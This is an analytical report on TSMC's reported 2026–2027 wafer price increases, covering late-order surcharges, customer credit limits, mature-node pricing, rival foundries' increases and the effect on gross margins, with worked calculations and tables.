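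Take a designer that may or may not need one more wafer, at the top of both ranges. The wafer costs $22,000 if the designer agrees to it early and $25,000 if it orders late. Waiting therefore risks $3,000. Agreeing early risks up to $22,000, if the designer must pay in full and has no use for the chips. With p for the probability that it will need the wafer, agreeing early is cheaper when:

p × $3,000 > (1 − p) × $22,000

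That requires p to be above 88%. If the designer could sell the unneeded chips later and lose only $3,000 on them, 50% would be enough. So the cancellation terms matter at least as much as the surcharge, and nobody has reported them.

Over-ordering does appear to cost customers something. TSMC held NT$234.23 billion (about $7.3 billion) in customer prepayments at the end of June, according to *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制 客户财务健康度成硬指标* (STAR Market Daily, 2026). A customer that has prepaid has more to lose by cancelling, depending on the refund terms. The same article reports that TSMC in principle does not let customers sublet or auction their capacity, although a few can cooperate by licensing masks. A designer that books too much therefore can't simply sell the surplus to a competitor.

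### Whether 10% to 15% is enough to ration wafers

The surcharge on late orders would put off very few AI companies. In theory, a higher price directs scarce wafers to the buyers that value speed most, because the others decide to wait, but $2,000 to $3,000 is small compared with the gross profit on a wafer. In the earlier example, a wafer yields 40 working dies, each for a component that costs $5,000 to build and sells for $20,000. The designer earns a gross profit of $15,000 on each component and $600,000 on the wafer, so the surcharge takes at most 0.5% of that profit.

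The surcharge would matter more to a designer with a thinner margin. If the same component sold for $6,250, a gross margin of 20%, the wafer would bring in $50,000 of gross profit and the surcharge would take 4% to 6% of it. The order would still be well worth placing. Customers were still raising their demand in October, three months after the reported end of the price talks, which suggests that the surcharge had not deterred them, though their final purchases may differ from what they tell TSMC they want.

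TSMC will still have to choose who gets the wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers on how to allocate them to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors. An AI server needs more than one of these, so a customer willing to pay extra for GPU wafers may still not get them. Wei has also said that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to hold back customers' growth. A designer that pays more for wafers gains little if the dies then have to wait for packaging, and the reports do not say whether an extra order comes with packaging capacity.

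### Checks on data centres

TSMC cannot rely on forecasts or price alone, so it also checks where the chips will go. Wei told analysts in July that the company was checking the progress of AI data centres, including the buildings, their locations and the server racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply in the United States. According to 张's transcript, Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

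These checks can catch errors that a chip designer may miss in its own forecast. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run a limited number of processors, no matter how many designers hope to supply them. If the building is a year late, its chips are needed a year later too, and TSMC could give those wafers to another customer in the meantime.

TSMC has published no figures from the inspections, and it has an interest in assuring investors that demand is real. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reported that the October call took place while Asian chip stocks were falling on worries about AI funding. Inspectors can also confirm that a building exists without knowing whether its owner will be able to pay for the chips. TSMC told analysts that it also considered cloud companies' finances and capital spending.

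### The November reports of credit limits

In mid-November, reports described a stricter financial test for TSMC's customers. TSMC reportedly sets a credit limit for each customer based on the customer's balance sheet, past losses, competitiveness and business outlook. If an order exceeds the limit, the customer has to pay the excess in cash. Some customers must also pay in advance to reserve capacity.

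Eastmoney's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), an item from the news agency Cailian Press, carried this story on the afternoon of 16 November and credited Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited unnamed insiders. STAR Market Daily credited the same newspaper about three hours later. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) instead names Kuai Keji, the site that TechSpot relied on, as the first to carry the story, in reports that appeared between 18 and 20 November. The later articles list nearly the same factors as the earlier ones, so Kuai Keji's "industry sources" were probably the Commercial Times's insiders.

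That leaves one newspaper as the source, and Faisal notes that TSMC has not confirmed the policy. It is also unclear whether the limits already apply. The Cailian Press headline says TSMC plans to supply capacity according to credit limits, while STAR Market Daily says the company has already set up the assessments.

Parts of the story are still easy to believe. TSMC had recorded the prepayments on its books months earlier. International accounting rules also require companies to estimate expected losses on unpaid bills, using past losses and the outlook, so some of what the insiders described may be routine. The demand for cash above a limit would be more significant news, but it has the least support.

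TSMC's accounts do not suggest that customers are paying late. It waited an average of 28 days for payment in the third quarter, one day less than in the second. At third-quarter sales levels, customers would owe it about $14 billion at any time, so it has good reason to watch their finances. Senior vice president Cliff Hou said on 23 November that customers had not adjusted their AI chip orders, according to Faisal. If the limits are in force, they have apparently not yet led customers to cut back.

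A fixed credit limit would make the price increases harder to finance. Suppose a chip designer with a $500 million limit has agreed to buy 25,000 wafers and now wants 5,000 more. At $20,000 each, the 30,000 wafers would cost $600 million, so the designer would need $100 million in cash. At the highest 2027 prices, the agreed wafers would cost $550 million and the extra ones $125 million. The designer would then need $175 million in cash, because its credit limit would not cover any of the $75 million increase.

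### Large buyers and newer ones

Large, established buyers start with an advantage. Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging, according to supply chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The surcharge should hardly affect Apple's phone processors, which TSMC counts as smartphone chips. Nvidia can agree to large volumes early because it sells enough different products that it can probably use the wafers for one of them.

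A young AI chip company has less sales history to forecast from and may have only one product. If it sells twice what it planned, its wafers cost 10% to 17.5% more on average. An established designer that exceeds its plan by 10% pays an average of about 6% to 11% more per wafer.

Still, a newcomer may prefer paying a surcharge to being refused capacity. If TSMC sells extra wafers to anyone who pays the higher price, a newcomer with enough money can get capacity that might otherwise have gone to an older customer. TSMC seems willing to supply newer customers. Chen reports that Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design business, gained 3nm capacity as Amazon's cloud division sent more AI chip designs to production. In July, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC depended too much on its five largest customers, and he answered that there were many new players in AI.

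Annapurna has Amazon's financial backing, however, and credit limits would be hardest on companies without such support. According to STAR Market Daily, firms that design custom AI chips for others owe TSMC for the wafers as soon as the wafers leave the factory, but collect from their own customers only after packaging and final delivery. They need more cash to cover that gap when orders are larger. MediaTek, GUC and Alchip, three Taiwanese companies in this business, have been arranging convertible bonds, share sales or bank loans. Wei said in July that TSMC does not finance its customers.

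Some of these firms work for very rich clients. TechSpot reports that investors expect GUC to earn revenue in 2027 from Google and Microsoft processors. If such a client pays part of the wafer bill in advance, the designer can order far more than it could afford alone. A designer that supplies neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing, is less likely to get this help. Four listed neoclouds had net debt of about 7.5 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, against about 0.1 times for six large technology companies, according to brokers' figures in STAR Market Daily.

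Industry sources told the same outlet that they expect large AI projects to get advanced wafers first and small ones to have much more trouble getting them. No one has yet named a company that TSMC turned away, but if the sources are right, a new chip company with a contract from Google could get its wafers before an older one that has to borrow.

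## The increase on mature nodes

TSMC also reportedly plans to raise prices by up to 10% at 12nm, 16nm, 28nm and older nodes. Competition for AI wafers does not directly explain the increase at 28nm. Mature nodes bring in about $33 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so a full 10% increase on every wafer would add $3.3 billion.

The actual increase will probably be smaller than 10%, which is best read as the maximum for any mature-node product. In September, DigiTimes reported that TSMC had settled on increases of 3% to 6% for 2027 (杨, 2026, *报道：台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*). Prices would rise most on advanced nodes, and TSMC would negotiate mature-node prices case by case, depending on the product, the customer and how full the production lines were. Economic Daily News had also expected a single-digit rise.

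### What designers make on older nodes

Many chips gain little from smaller transistors. A power-management chip converts incoming electricity to the lower, steady voltage that a processor needs, and the smallest transistors could not withstand the input voltage. A display driver, which controls the pixels of a screen, also needs high voltages. Car and industrial controllers stay on older nodes partly because car makers do not want to test a new version of a chip they have already approved. Wi-Fi and other networking chips often use 28nm, 16nm or 12nm.

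Demand for these products varied widely in 2026. The table combines C.C. Wei's July remarks with three publications from TrendForce and its news service: *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026), *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) and *UMC, VIS, PSMC Reportedly Eye Mature-Node Price Hikes Up to 10%* (2026).

| Product | Nodes mentioned | Demand or supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
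| Power-management chips and power switches | 0.18 micron (180nm) to 55nm | Short, because of AI servers |
| Image sensors | – | Strong at TSMC; smaller foundries are cutting low-margin output |
| Display drivers | 90nm and 80nm; 16nm for some OLED screens | TSMC is ending the older processes while 16nm grows |
| Silicon interposers, which connect the dies in an AI package | 65nm and 55nm | Growing |
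| FPGAs, chips that the buyer can rewire after manufacture | 40nm and 28nm | Growing with AI |
| Car and industrial chips | – | Stabilising in March |

### Wei's account of demand

On 16 July Wei told analysts that mature-node demand was "not that strong" outside areas such as power management and image sensors. Asked about tight supply at mature nodes, he said only AI-related products were short, according to LSEG's transcript of the call. He named power-management chips at 0.18 micron and 90nm, and sensors that collect data for AI data centres to analyse.

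Five days later, Nikkei named the 12nm, 16nm and 28nm nodes, which Wei had not mentioned. By then, TSMC had told several chip designers that their mature-node prices would rise.

Nikkei's wording may account for part of the mismatch. The reported increase also covers older nodes, such as 90nm and 0.18 micron, and the three named nodes may be only the best-known examples. Even so, TSMC would be charging more for products when its chief executive had just described demand for them as weak.

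Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese foundry SMIC, gave a similar account of demand, as 丰 (2026) reports in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨*. Zhao said that AI directly raises demand for advanced logic chips and very mature analog chips. According to him, no chips made on the 40nm and 28nm nodes in between go directly into AI computing, and these nodes fill up only when orders spill over from the two ends. TrendForce counts FPGAs made on these nodes among the AI uses, so Zhao's claim may be too strong, but FPGAs are a small business next to the phone, television and car chips made there.

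DigiTimes' sources described a very different situation in September, saying that TSMC's processes at 45nm and below were full and that its 8-inch factories were running above 100% of their rated capacity. Demand may have picked up in two months. A factory can also be full when demand is weak. If TSMC removes a third of a factory's machines, a third fewer orders will keep the rest busy.

### Closures and higher costs

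TSMC has been removing mature capacity. In April, TrendForce reported that the company had begun consolidating the first four phases of its Fab 12 and was sending customers last-time-buy notices, which offer a final chance to order before a process ends. In May, TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) forecast that TSMC would cut its 12-inch mature capacity gradually over one to three years. It cannot go much faster because customers for advanced chips also need TSMC to make supporting parts, such as server management chips, and other customers need time to approve a different foundry. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research also said TSMC's reallocation of capacity was tightening mature supply, according to TechNode.

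Wei told analysts that TSMC was continuing "to increase, not decrease" mature capacity, but he limited this to higher-value products, citing a factory in Japan for image sensors and one in Germany for car and industrial chips. His statement and TrendForce's can both be true, because TSMC can open specialised lines abroad while it closes general ones in Taiwan. An image-sensor line in Japan does not replace a general line in Taiwan for a company that designs cheap display drivers.

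A price increase would help TSMC carry out these closures. Customers with low-margin products would have a reason to move elsewhere, and those that stayed would pay more for the remaining capacity. TSMC has not described this as its aim, but it fits the strategy Wei laid out. It would also explain why the increase differs between products. TSMC is ending its 90nm and 80nm high-voltage processes, while its 16nm high-voltage process is gaining orders because Apple is adopting it widely for OLED display drivers. TSMC could probably charge more for those 16nm wafers than for wafers of cheap consumer chips.

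The timing fits less well. TrendForce wrote in May that 12-inch mature nodes were not yet in severe shortage, and it expected TSMC's cuts to have their full effect only after the second half of 2027, well after the planned January increase. Customers might still accept the increase to secure their supply for later years.

Nikkei's sources instead attributed the increase to the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories, according to TechNews 科技新報's *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026). Costs that every foundry shares can push up prices even when demand is weak, because customers cannot find a foundry that avoids them. These costs also make up a larger share of the price of cheap wafers. TweakTown's *12-inch polished Silicon Wafer Prices could rise over 40% in 2027* (2026) is about the blank discs that foundries buy. If a blank disc costs $120 today, a 40% rise adds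 $48, which is 1.6% of the price of a $3,000 wafer at 28nm but only 0.24% of the price of a $20,000 wafer at 3nm.

That still leaves most of a 10% increase unexplained. On the $3,000 wafer, the costs of chemicals, gases, energy and labour would have to rise by another $252 to account for the full $300. Higher equipment prices hardly affect lines whose machines TSMC bought many years ago. Shared costs could explain a 3% increase much more easily than a 10% one.

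### What other foundries charge

Several smaller foundries raised their mature-node prices before TSMC. The table uses the increases that 丰 collected.

| Foundry | Increase | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC (China) | Size not given | December 2025 |
| Vanguard (Taiwan) | Size not disclosed | April 2026 |
| Nexchip (China) | 10% | 1 June 2026 |
| PSMC (Taiwan) | 10% to 15% on logic chips, 45% on memory chips | July 2026 |
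| UMC (Taiwan) | Size not given | Second half of 2026 |

Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, raised prices before Nexchip did, according to TrendForce News' *China's No.3 Foundry Nexchip to Hike Prices 10% from June* (2026). In the second quarter, Hua Hong ran at 102.8% of its rated capacity but earned a gross margin of only 16.5%, so it had an obvious reason to charge more.

The foundries mostly blamed costs. Vanguard's letter of 13 March listed equipment, materials, energy, precious metals, labour and transport, and UMC's April letter was similar. Suppliers would rather cite higher costs to customers than stronger bargaining power, so the letters do not establish why prices rose. TrendForce News reported that UMC had also called the pricing environment "indeed more favorable than before".

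These increases made it easier for TSMC to follow. For example, if a 28nm wafer costs $3,000 at TSMC and $2,700 at a rival, and the rival raises its price by 10%, to $2,970, a customer saves only 1% by leaving TSMC. If TSMC then raises its own price by 10%, to $3,300, the rival is 10% cheaper again. TSMC also had room to raise mature-node prices because it had not done so for more than three years.

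Closures and rivals' price increases together are the most convincing explanation for a rise at 28nm, with higher costs adding a few percent. Rivals' prices explain less of the increase at 12nm and 16nm. Several foundries sell 28nm wafers, but fewer offer the FinFET transistors used in 12nm and 16nm chips, so TSMC had less need to wait for others to raise those prices first. Customers' lack of alternatives probably matters more at 12nm and 16nm, though the evidence is thinner than for 28nm.

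UMC said in September that if supply stayed as tight, its 2027 price increase would be larger than the one in the second half of 2026 and would cover more products, according to Cailian Press's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026). It expected to use more than 90% of its capacity that quarter and to earn a gross margin of around 35%. TrendForce's November forecast was for increases of 5% to 20% across the industry, with the sharpest on 8-inch wafers. TechSpot reported that TrendForce attributed this to manufacturing costs and to AI and server demand.

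Analysts quoted in 三立新聞網's *代工獲利向上！成熟製程產能利用率衝高 必看「晶圓3雄」* (2026) expected price increases of 4% to 8% on both wafer sizes in the first quarter of 2027. This fits TrendForce's range if some foundries raise prices again later in the year. Under TrendForce's range, an 8-inch customer that already paid 5% to 15% more in the first half of 2026 would pay 10% to 38% more than before the increases began (1.05 × 1.05 and 1.15 × 1.20).

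Not every announced increase will take effect. In June, TrendForce noted that many customers were trying to postpone the increases planned for the second half of 2026 because expensive memory was hurting sales of consumer electronics. I-Connect007's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* had warned that weak consumer markets might limit how much foundries could charge. However, Nexchip's customers have already accepted higher prices for the first half of 2027.

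### Why 8-inch capacity is tight

An 8-inch wafer is 200 mm across and has 44% of the area of a 12-inch wafer. Foundries get more chips from each 12-inch wafer, so for years they have built nearly all their new factories for that size. The 8-inch factories that remain mostly run old processes such as 0.18 micron, which suit power chips well.

The largest owners are now closing some of these factories. TSMC began to reduce its 8-inch capacity in 2025 and aims to stop production at some sites by 2027, according to GMT8Press's summary of a TrendForce forecast. Samsung is cutting faster. SMIC and UMC planned small expansions, but TrendForce expected global 8-inch capacity to shrink by about 0.3% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. Samsung plans to shut its last 8-inch foundry lines by the end of 2030 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to exit 8-inch foundry business by 2030, report says*), so its South Korean customers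 will have to look for capacity at competitors that are nearly full.

Meanwhile, AI servers need many power chips. Zhao said a rack with 72 GPUs uses more than 16,000 devices for power management alone, or over 220 per GPU. Each additional AI processor made on an advanced line therefore also creates orders for mature ones.

TrendForce estimates that the ten largest foundries will use 88% of their 8-inch capacity in 2026, up from around 80% in 2025. Demand accounts for most of that rise. If these foundries' capacity shrank by 2.4%, as TrendForce forecast for the world, their output grew by about 7%:

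0.976 × 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.074

Without the closures, the same output would have used about 86% of capacity, so extra wafers account for roughly six of the eight percentage points and the closures for two. The closures matter more for the future, since TrendForce expects 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking through the first half of 2027.

Foundries are also giving more of their remaining capacity to power chips, which earn them more than display drivers or image sensors do. Existing customers can therefore lose capacity even at a factory that is growing. According to TrendForce, Vanguard expanded its Fab 5 by more than it first planned, but assigned much of the extra output to power switches for the Japanese chipmaker Renesas and reduced Qualcomm's yearly allocation.

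The 12-inch mature nodes, which include those that Nikkei named, have more room to grow, and Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of their expansion. TrendForce's *2026 Foundry Outlook* still described these nodes as weak, but by the end of June prices had begun to rise by 5% to 10% at several nodes where supply was tighter.

### The effect on Taiwanese chip designers

Taiwan's smaller chip designers often sell inexpensive chips in competitive markets, so higher wafer prices can take a large part of their profit. According to *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成* (黃, 2026), the November notices from several foundries announced increases of 10% to more than 20%, and the designers that received them estimated that their gross margins would fall by 4 to 5 percentage points if they did not raise their own prices.

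The figure is plausible. If a designer's own prices stay the same, then:

fall in gross margin = wafer price increase × wafers' share of production cost × (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a chip sells for $1.00 and costs $0.60 to produce, for a gross margin of 40%. If wafers account for half of that cost, or $0.30, a 15% increase in wafer prices adds 4.5 cents to the cost and lowers the margin to 35.5%. The table shows the effect of different wafer shares and price increases, with the initial margin held at 40%.

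| Wafer price increase | Wafers are 40% of cost | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 15% | 3.6 points | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 20% | 4.8 points | 6.0 points | 7.2 points |

If wafers make up half of a chip's cost, the November estimate of a 4 to 5 point fall in margin implies an average price increase of about 13% to 17%, near the middle of the range in the notices. TSMC's reported maximum increase of 10% would reduce margin by 3 points, and the 3% to 6% reported by DigiTimes would reduce it by only 0.9 to 1.8 points. A designer that buys all its wafers from TSMC should therefore lose less margin than estimated in November.

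To keep its 40% margin after a 15% increase, the designer has to raise its price from $1.00 to $1.075. Chips take months to produce, so the higher costs should reach designers' accounts around March or April. Designers hope to agree on new prices with their customers before April, since any delay means selling chips that cost more to make at the old price. For some of them, this is the second cost increase in two quarters, and packaging companies may raise their prices again as well.

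Chip designers could not move to another foundry in time to avoid the increase. TrendForce puts the wait from a new product's tape-out to mass production at nearly a year. A designer that heard from TSMC in July and started work at once would still have no chips from the new foundry to sell in January. Some customers for display drivers and image sensors have nonetheless been moving to Chinese foundries, which offer steadier prices and supply.

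杨 reports that designers can pass on the most of their higher costs with expensive GPUs and custom AI chips, while competition makes this harder with microcontrollers, power-management chips and consumer chips. But large suppliers of these more competitive products have also raised prices. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics announced its third increase of 2026 in August, and many Chinese designers raised prices by 10% to 20% during the year. A Taiwanese designer that asks for 7.5% more is less likely to lose the order if its competitors have also raised prices.

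Cheap chips are the hardest to keep profitable. If a chip has a gross margin of 20% and wafers are again half of its cost, a 15% increase in wafer prices cuts the margin to 14%, which may not cover the designer's engineers and sales staff. Some companies are prepared to drop such products or leave markets if their customers refuse to share the cost, according to TechSpot. They would use the wafers for custom AI chips and specialised power-management chips instead. Appliance and television makers that buy the cheap chips would then have to find another supplier, quite possibly one that uses a Chinese foundry.

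## Whether costs or bargaining power explain the increases

TSMC's costs are rising, but its accounts suggest the rise is too small to require a general price increase of 10%. The shortage of advanced chips lets TSMC charge more than its costs require. It is harder to explain why the company isn't asking for much more than 10%.

### The reasons in the reports

The sources behind Nikkei's article mostly blamed costs. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다*, calls higher production costs the main reason and lists raw materials, equipment, and new factories in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden. Evertiq gives the same three costs. Neither mentions electricity, although the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard listed energy in its letter to customers.

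Tom's Hardware, summarising the same Nikkei article, put AI demand first and costs second, so each outlet may have ranked the reasons itself. TechSpot had already attributed the January 2026 increase to "rising production costs and sustained global demand". Because the same reasons were given for that increase, they don't explain the size of the 2027 one.

Culpium's sources said senior leaders had been telling TSMC's sales teams since early 2026 to find ways to charge more. Managers reportedly said TSMC had seen memory makers benefit from higher prices and wanted to do the same, and they reportedly told staff to justify the increases by the value of TSMC's technology. This is one journalist's account, but it concerns TSMC's motive, while the list of costs may only be what TSMC told customers.

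### TSMC's margins before the increase

TSMC's gross margin rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025 and reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, when the price talks began. If higher costs were forcing TSMC to raise prices, the margin should have been falling. The table takes its recent figures from LSEG's transcripts of two earnings calls, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and the July call, and from 张's transcript of the October call.

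| Quarter | Gross margin | Main reasons TSMC gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 62.3% | – |
| First quarter 2026 | 66.2% | Cost improvements, fuller factories, exchange rate |
| Second quarter 2026 | 67.7% | Cost improvements and fuller factories, partly offset by overseas factories |
| Third quarter 2026 | 66.4% | Start of 2nm production |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) | 65% to 67% | 2nm and overseas factories, partly offset by cost improvements |

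Running factories closer to capacity lowers the average cost of a wafer, because a machine costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. TSMC has little left to gain this way. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) puts its factory utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter, so the same factories would make only 3.5% more wafers at 100%.

Higher prices probably helped too, although finance chief Wendell Huang did not list them as a cause. If TSMC raised its average price by 3% in January 2026, that would account for about 1.1 points of the 3.9-point gain in first-quarter margin.

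The fall in the third quarter was small and expected. Operating margin, which also subtracts research and administrative costs, was 58.7%, above TSMC's forecast of 56% to 58%, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*.

### How much costs would have to rise

At a gross margin of 66%, the midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast, a wafer sold for $100 costs $34 to make. If that cost stays the same, price increases of 5% and 10% give:

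(105 − 34) / 105 = 67.6%

(110 − 34) / 110 = 69.1%

The table adds higher costs to the calculation.

| Rise in TSMC's costs | Margin with no price increase | With a 5% increase | With a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| 5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 59.2% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| 29% | 56.1% | 58.2% | 60.1% |

A 10% price increase leaves TSMC's margin unchanged only if costs also rise by 10%, and even then its profit per wafer grows. If a wafer sells for $100 and costs $34 to make, raising both figures by 10% increases the profit from $66 to $72.60. To keep the same $66 profit, TSMC would need to charge only $103.40. With a 10% price increase, costs could rise by about 29% before TSMC earned less per wafer than it does now.

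TSMC could also absorb a large increase in costs and still meet its long-term target. In April, it was aiming for a gross margin of 56% or higher, according to LSEG's transcript. Without a price increase, costs would have to rise by about 29% to bring the margin down from 66% to that level. However, the target covers a whole business cycle, including years when some machines stand idle, so a 66% margin in a boom doesn't mean that TSMC is 10 points ahead of plan.

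The smaller increases that DigiTimes reported in September are easier to justify by costs. An average price increase of 3% to 6% would raise the margin to between 67.0% and 67.9% if costs did not change, but an equal percentage increase in costs would cancel the gain.

Culpium estimated that an average increase of 5% in the second half of 2026 could add 2 points or more to the full-year margin, which looks too high. An extra 5% on $70 billion of sales is $3.5 billion, or about 2.2% of $160 billion in annual revenue, which is probably where the 2 points come from. But the $3.5 billion also increases the revenue that the margin is measured against, so a 66% margin would rise by only about 0.7 points.

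### The cost of new factories

TSMC describes the cost of new factories as margin dilution, the number of percentage points the factories take off its average gross margin. Each good chip from a new production line costs more at first because the cost of the new machines is spread over few wafers and the yield is usually lower. That cost falls as output grows and the process improves.

In July, Huang expected 2nm production to reduce the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The April forecast had been 2 to 3 points for the full year. The second half should bring in about 57% of 2026 revenue, so a loss of 3 to 4 points in that half comes to about 1.7 to 2.3 points over the year, which is closer to the April forecast.

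The third-quarter results suggest that TSMC's gross margin on 2nm was low, at roughly 12% to 25%. If wafers brought in 85% of revenue and 2nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue, then 2nm accounted for about 6.8% of the total. Its margin would have to be in that range to lower the company's average gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points. The estimate is sensitive to the exact size of that reduction in the third quarter, which TSMC did not give.

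Most of this cost is already in the current margin. Without 2nm, the third-quarter margin would have been around 70%. TSMC would need a price increase to pay for 2nm in 2027 only if the dilution grew or if it wanted to return to 70% sooner. The dilution could persist for a while because TSMC plans to more than double 2nm capacity in 2027, but it is normal for a new node to lower TSMC's margin. 3nm entered production at the end of 2022 and was due to reach the company's average margin in the second half of 2026. If 2nm takes equally long, it will reach the average around 2029, a year after TSMC starts volume production of its next node, A14.

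The overseas factories are a better reason to raise prices in 2027, because more of their cost is still to come. Huang said in October, according to 张, that they would take nearly 2 points off the margin in 2026 and 3 to 4 points a year over the next several years, as more American factories start up. The increase still to come is therefore about 1 to 2 points. To return a margin of 65% or 64% to 66%, TSMC would have to raise its average price by:

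35 / 34 − 1 = 2.9%

36 / 34 − 1 = 5.9%

That nearly matches the 3% to 6% that DigiTimes reported. The match may be a coincidence, and TSMC will not incur all the overseas costs in January 2027. Still, a company protecting its margin from the cost of those factories could reasonably ask for an increase of this size, though it could not justify 10% across the board on the same grounds.

A general increase would also make customers that buy only Taiwanese wafers help pay for production in Arizona. C.C. Wei's October remark that prices vary by place of production suggests that TSMC wants customers that buy Arizona wafers to pay at least some of that cost. SETN presented the remark as a response to the pressure that 2nm and overseas expansion put on margins.

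### Equipment, materials and capital spending

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. On that month's call, Wei cited growing demand first, then the higher prices TSMC was paying for its tools because of inflation. He did not say how much tool prices had risen.

Higher tool prices raise the cost of a wafer slowly because accountants spread the price of a machine over the years it is in use, as depreciation. An analyst on the April call noted that some 3nm equipment bought for the 2022 launch would be fully depreciated by 2027, which implies a depreciation period of about five years.

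The midpoint of TSMC's capital budget rose by $8 billion between January and July. Even if inflation caused the entire increase, it would add $1.6 billion a year to depreciation, or 0.9% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If inflation added $8 billion to spending in each of five years, the extra depreciation would eventually reach $8 billion a year, or 4.3% of current revenue, though revenue should be much larger by then. These figures could be too low because the January budget may already have included some inflation, but tool prices alone are unlikely to explain a 10% price increase in 2027.

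As the first 3nm machines become fully depreciated, wafers made on them will cost less to produce. Huang said in April that margins on fully depreciated nodes are generally very high. But TSMC is adding several 3nm factories, and the cost of their new machines will offset some of the benefit.

TSMC's capital budget has not grown relative to its sales. In April, the company expected to spend close to $56 billion and to increase its revenue by more than 30%, which put spending at about 35% of revenue. By October, the midpoint of its spending forecast was $62 billion and its growth forecast was 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), so spending was still about 35% of revenue. Huang had said in April that he did not expect that share to jump in the next several years.

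TSMC also does not need higher prices to fund its investment. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in about NT$2.4 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.29 trillion on plant and equipment. It held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. 张 cites bank forecasts that its spending will rise sharply in 2027, to $85 billion (Goldman Sachs) or $90 billion (UBS). At the third-quarter rate, its operations would bring in about $116 billion in cash a year, enough to cover either amount.

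Materials are the least documented cost. Huang warned in April that conflict in the Middle East would probably make certain chemicals and gases more expensive, but said it was too early to estimate the effect. He did not mention these materials when he explained the changes in TSMC's margin in July and October, so any increase in their cost was apparently too small to affect the margin much.

### The gap between demand and supply

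Customers want far more advanced wafers than TSMC can make. On the July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for 3nm and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the true figure was larger. Wei would not give a number but called the shortfall "a very big gap". 郑 reports that in October Wei said the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their demand as TSMC added capacity.

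Wei told analysts in July that demand would be very strong until probably 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip along the way. TSMC cannot close the gap quickly, because a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Wei has an interest in sounding confident to investors, but the company is also committing its own money. In October it announced another 3nm factory in Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2028.

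A 10% price increase will not balance supply and demand. If customers want 130 wafers for every 100 that TSMC can make, the increase would end the shortage only if it led them to cut their orders by 23%. If they want 150, they would have to cut their orders by a third. AI chip designers would hardly do so, given how much profit they earn on each wafer. TSMC could therefore raise prices for these customers by much more than 10% and still sell every wafer.

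The reported differences between the increases also point to bargaining power. An AI processor and a phone processor made on the same node go through much the same production steps, so higher costs should raise both prices by about the same percentage. Yet DigiTimes reported that TSMC would charge 10% more for large AI processors in 2026 and 5% more for phone processors. Larger dies may need more testing, but that is unlikely to double the increase. For 2027, Nikkei's sources described a surcharge only on high-performance computing (HPC) chips. AI customers can afford to pay more, which explains these differences better than production costs do.

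The shortage explains less about the price increases on mature nodes, where demand for some products is weak. Most plausibly, rising costs, mostly from overseas factories, account for a few percentage points of the increase on advanced nodes, and TSMC can ask for the rest because customers need its wafers.

### Why TSMC does not charge far more

Memory makers responded very differently to their own shortage, raising prices by 65% to 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Culpium. TechSpot reports that prices had increased fivefold since the previous year. Wei joked in July that he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin, then reversed the digits and said he would be happy with 68%.

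TSMC would have to raise the price of a wafer that costs $34 to make from $100 to about $243, or 143%, to earn an 86% margin. A 68% margin would require a price of $106.25. That increase of about 6% is well within the reported range, but a joke is weak evidence of TSMC's target margin.

Wei's reasons for restraint included customers' survival and their trust that TSMC would not raise prices suddenly. In April he had similarly called customers partners.

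Survival is a real concern for some customers but not for others. The table applies the 143% increase to three examples from earlier sections.

| Product | Added cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap chip sold for $1.00, with $0.30 of wafer cost | $0.43 | More than the designer's whole gross profit of $0.40 |
| 3nm processor in an $800 phone | About $56 | 7% of the phone's price |
| Wafer of large AI dies at $20,000 | $28,600 | About 5% of the designer's $600,000 gross profit |

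The maker of the cheap chip would have to raise its price sharply or stop selling it, while the AI chip designer would barely be affected. TSMC already seems to set different increases for different customers, so it could spare the weaker ones and still charge AI companies far more. Concern for customers' survival therefore does not explain why TSMC hasn't raised AI companies' prices by that much.

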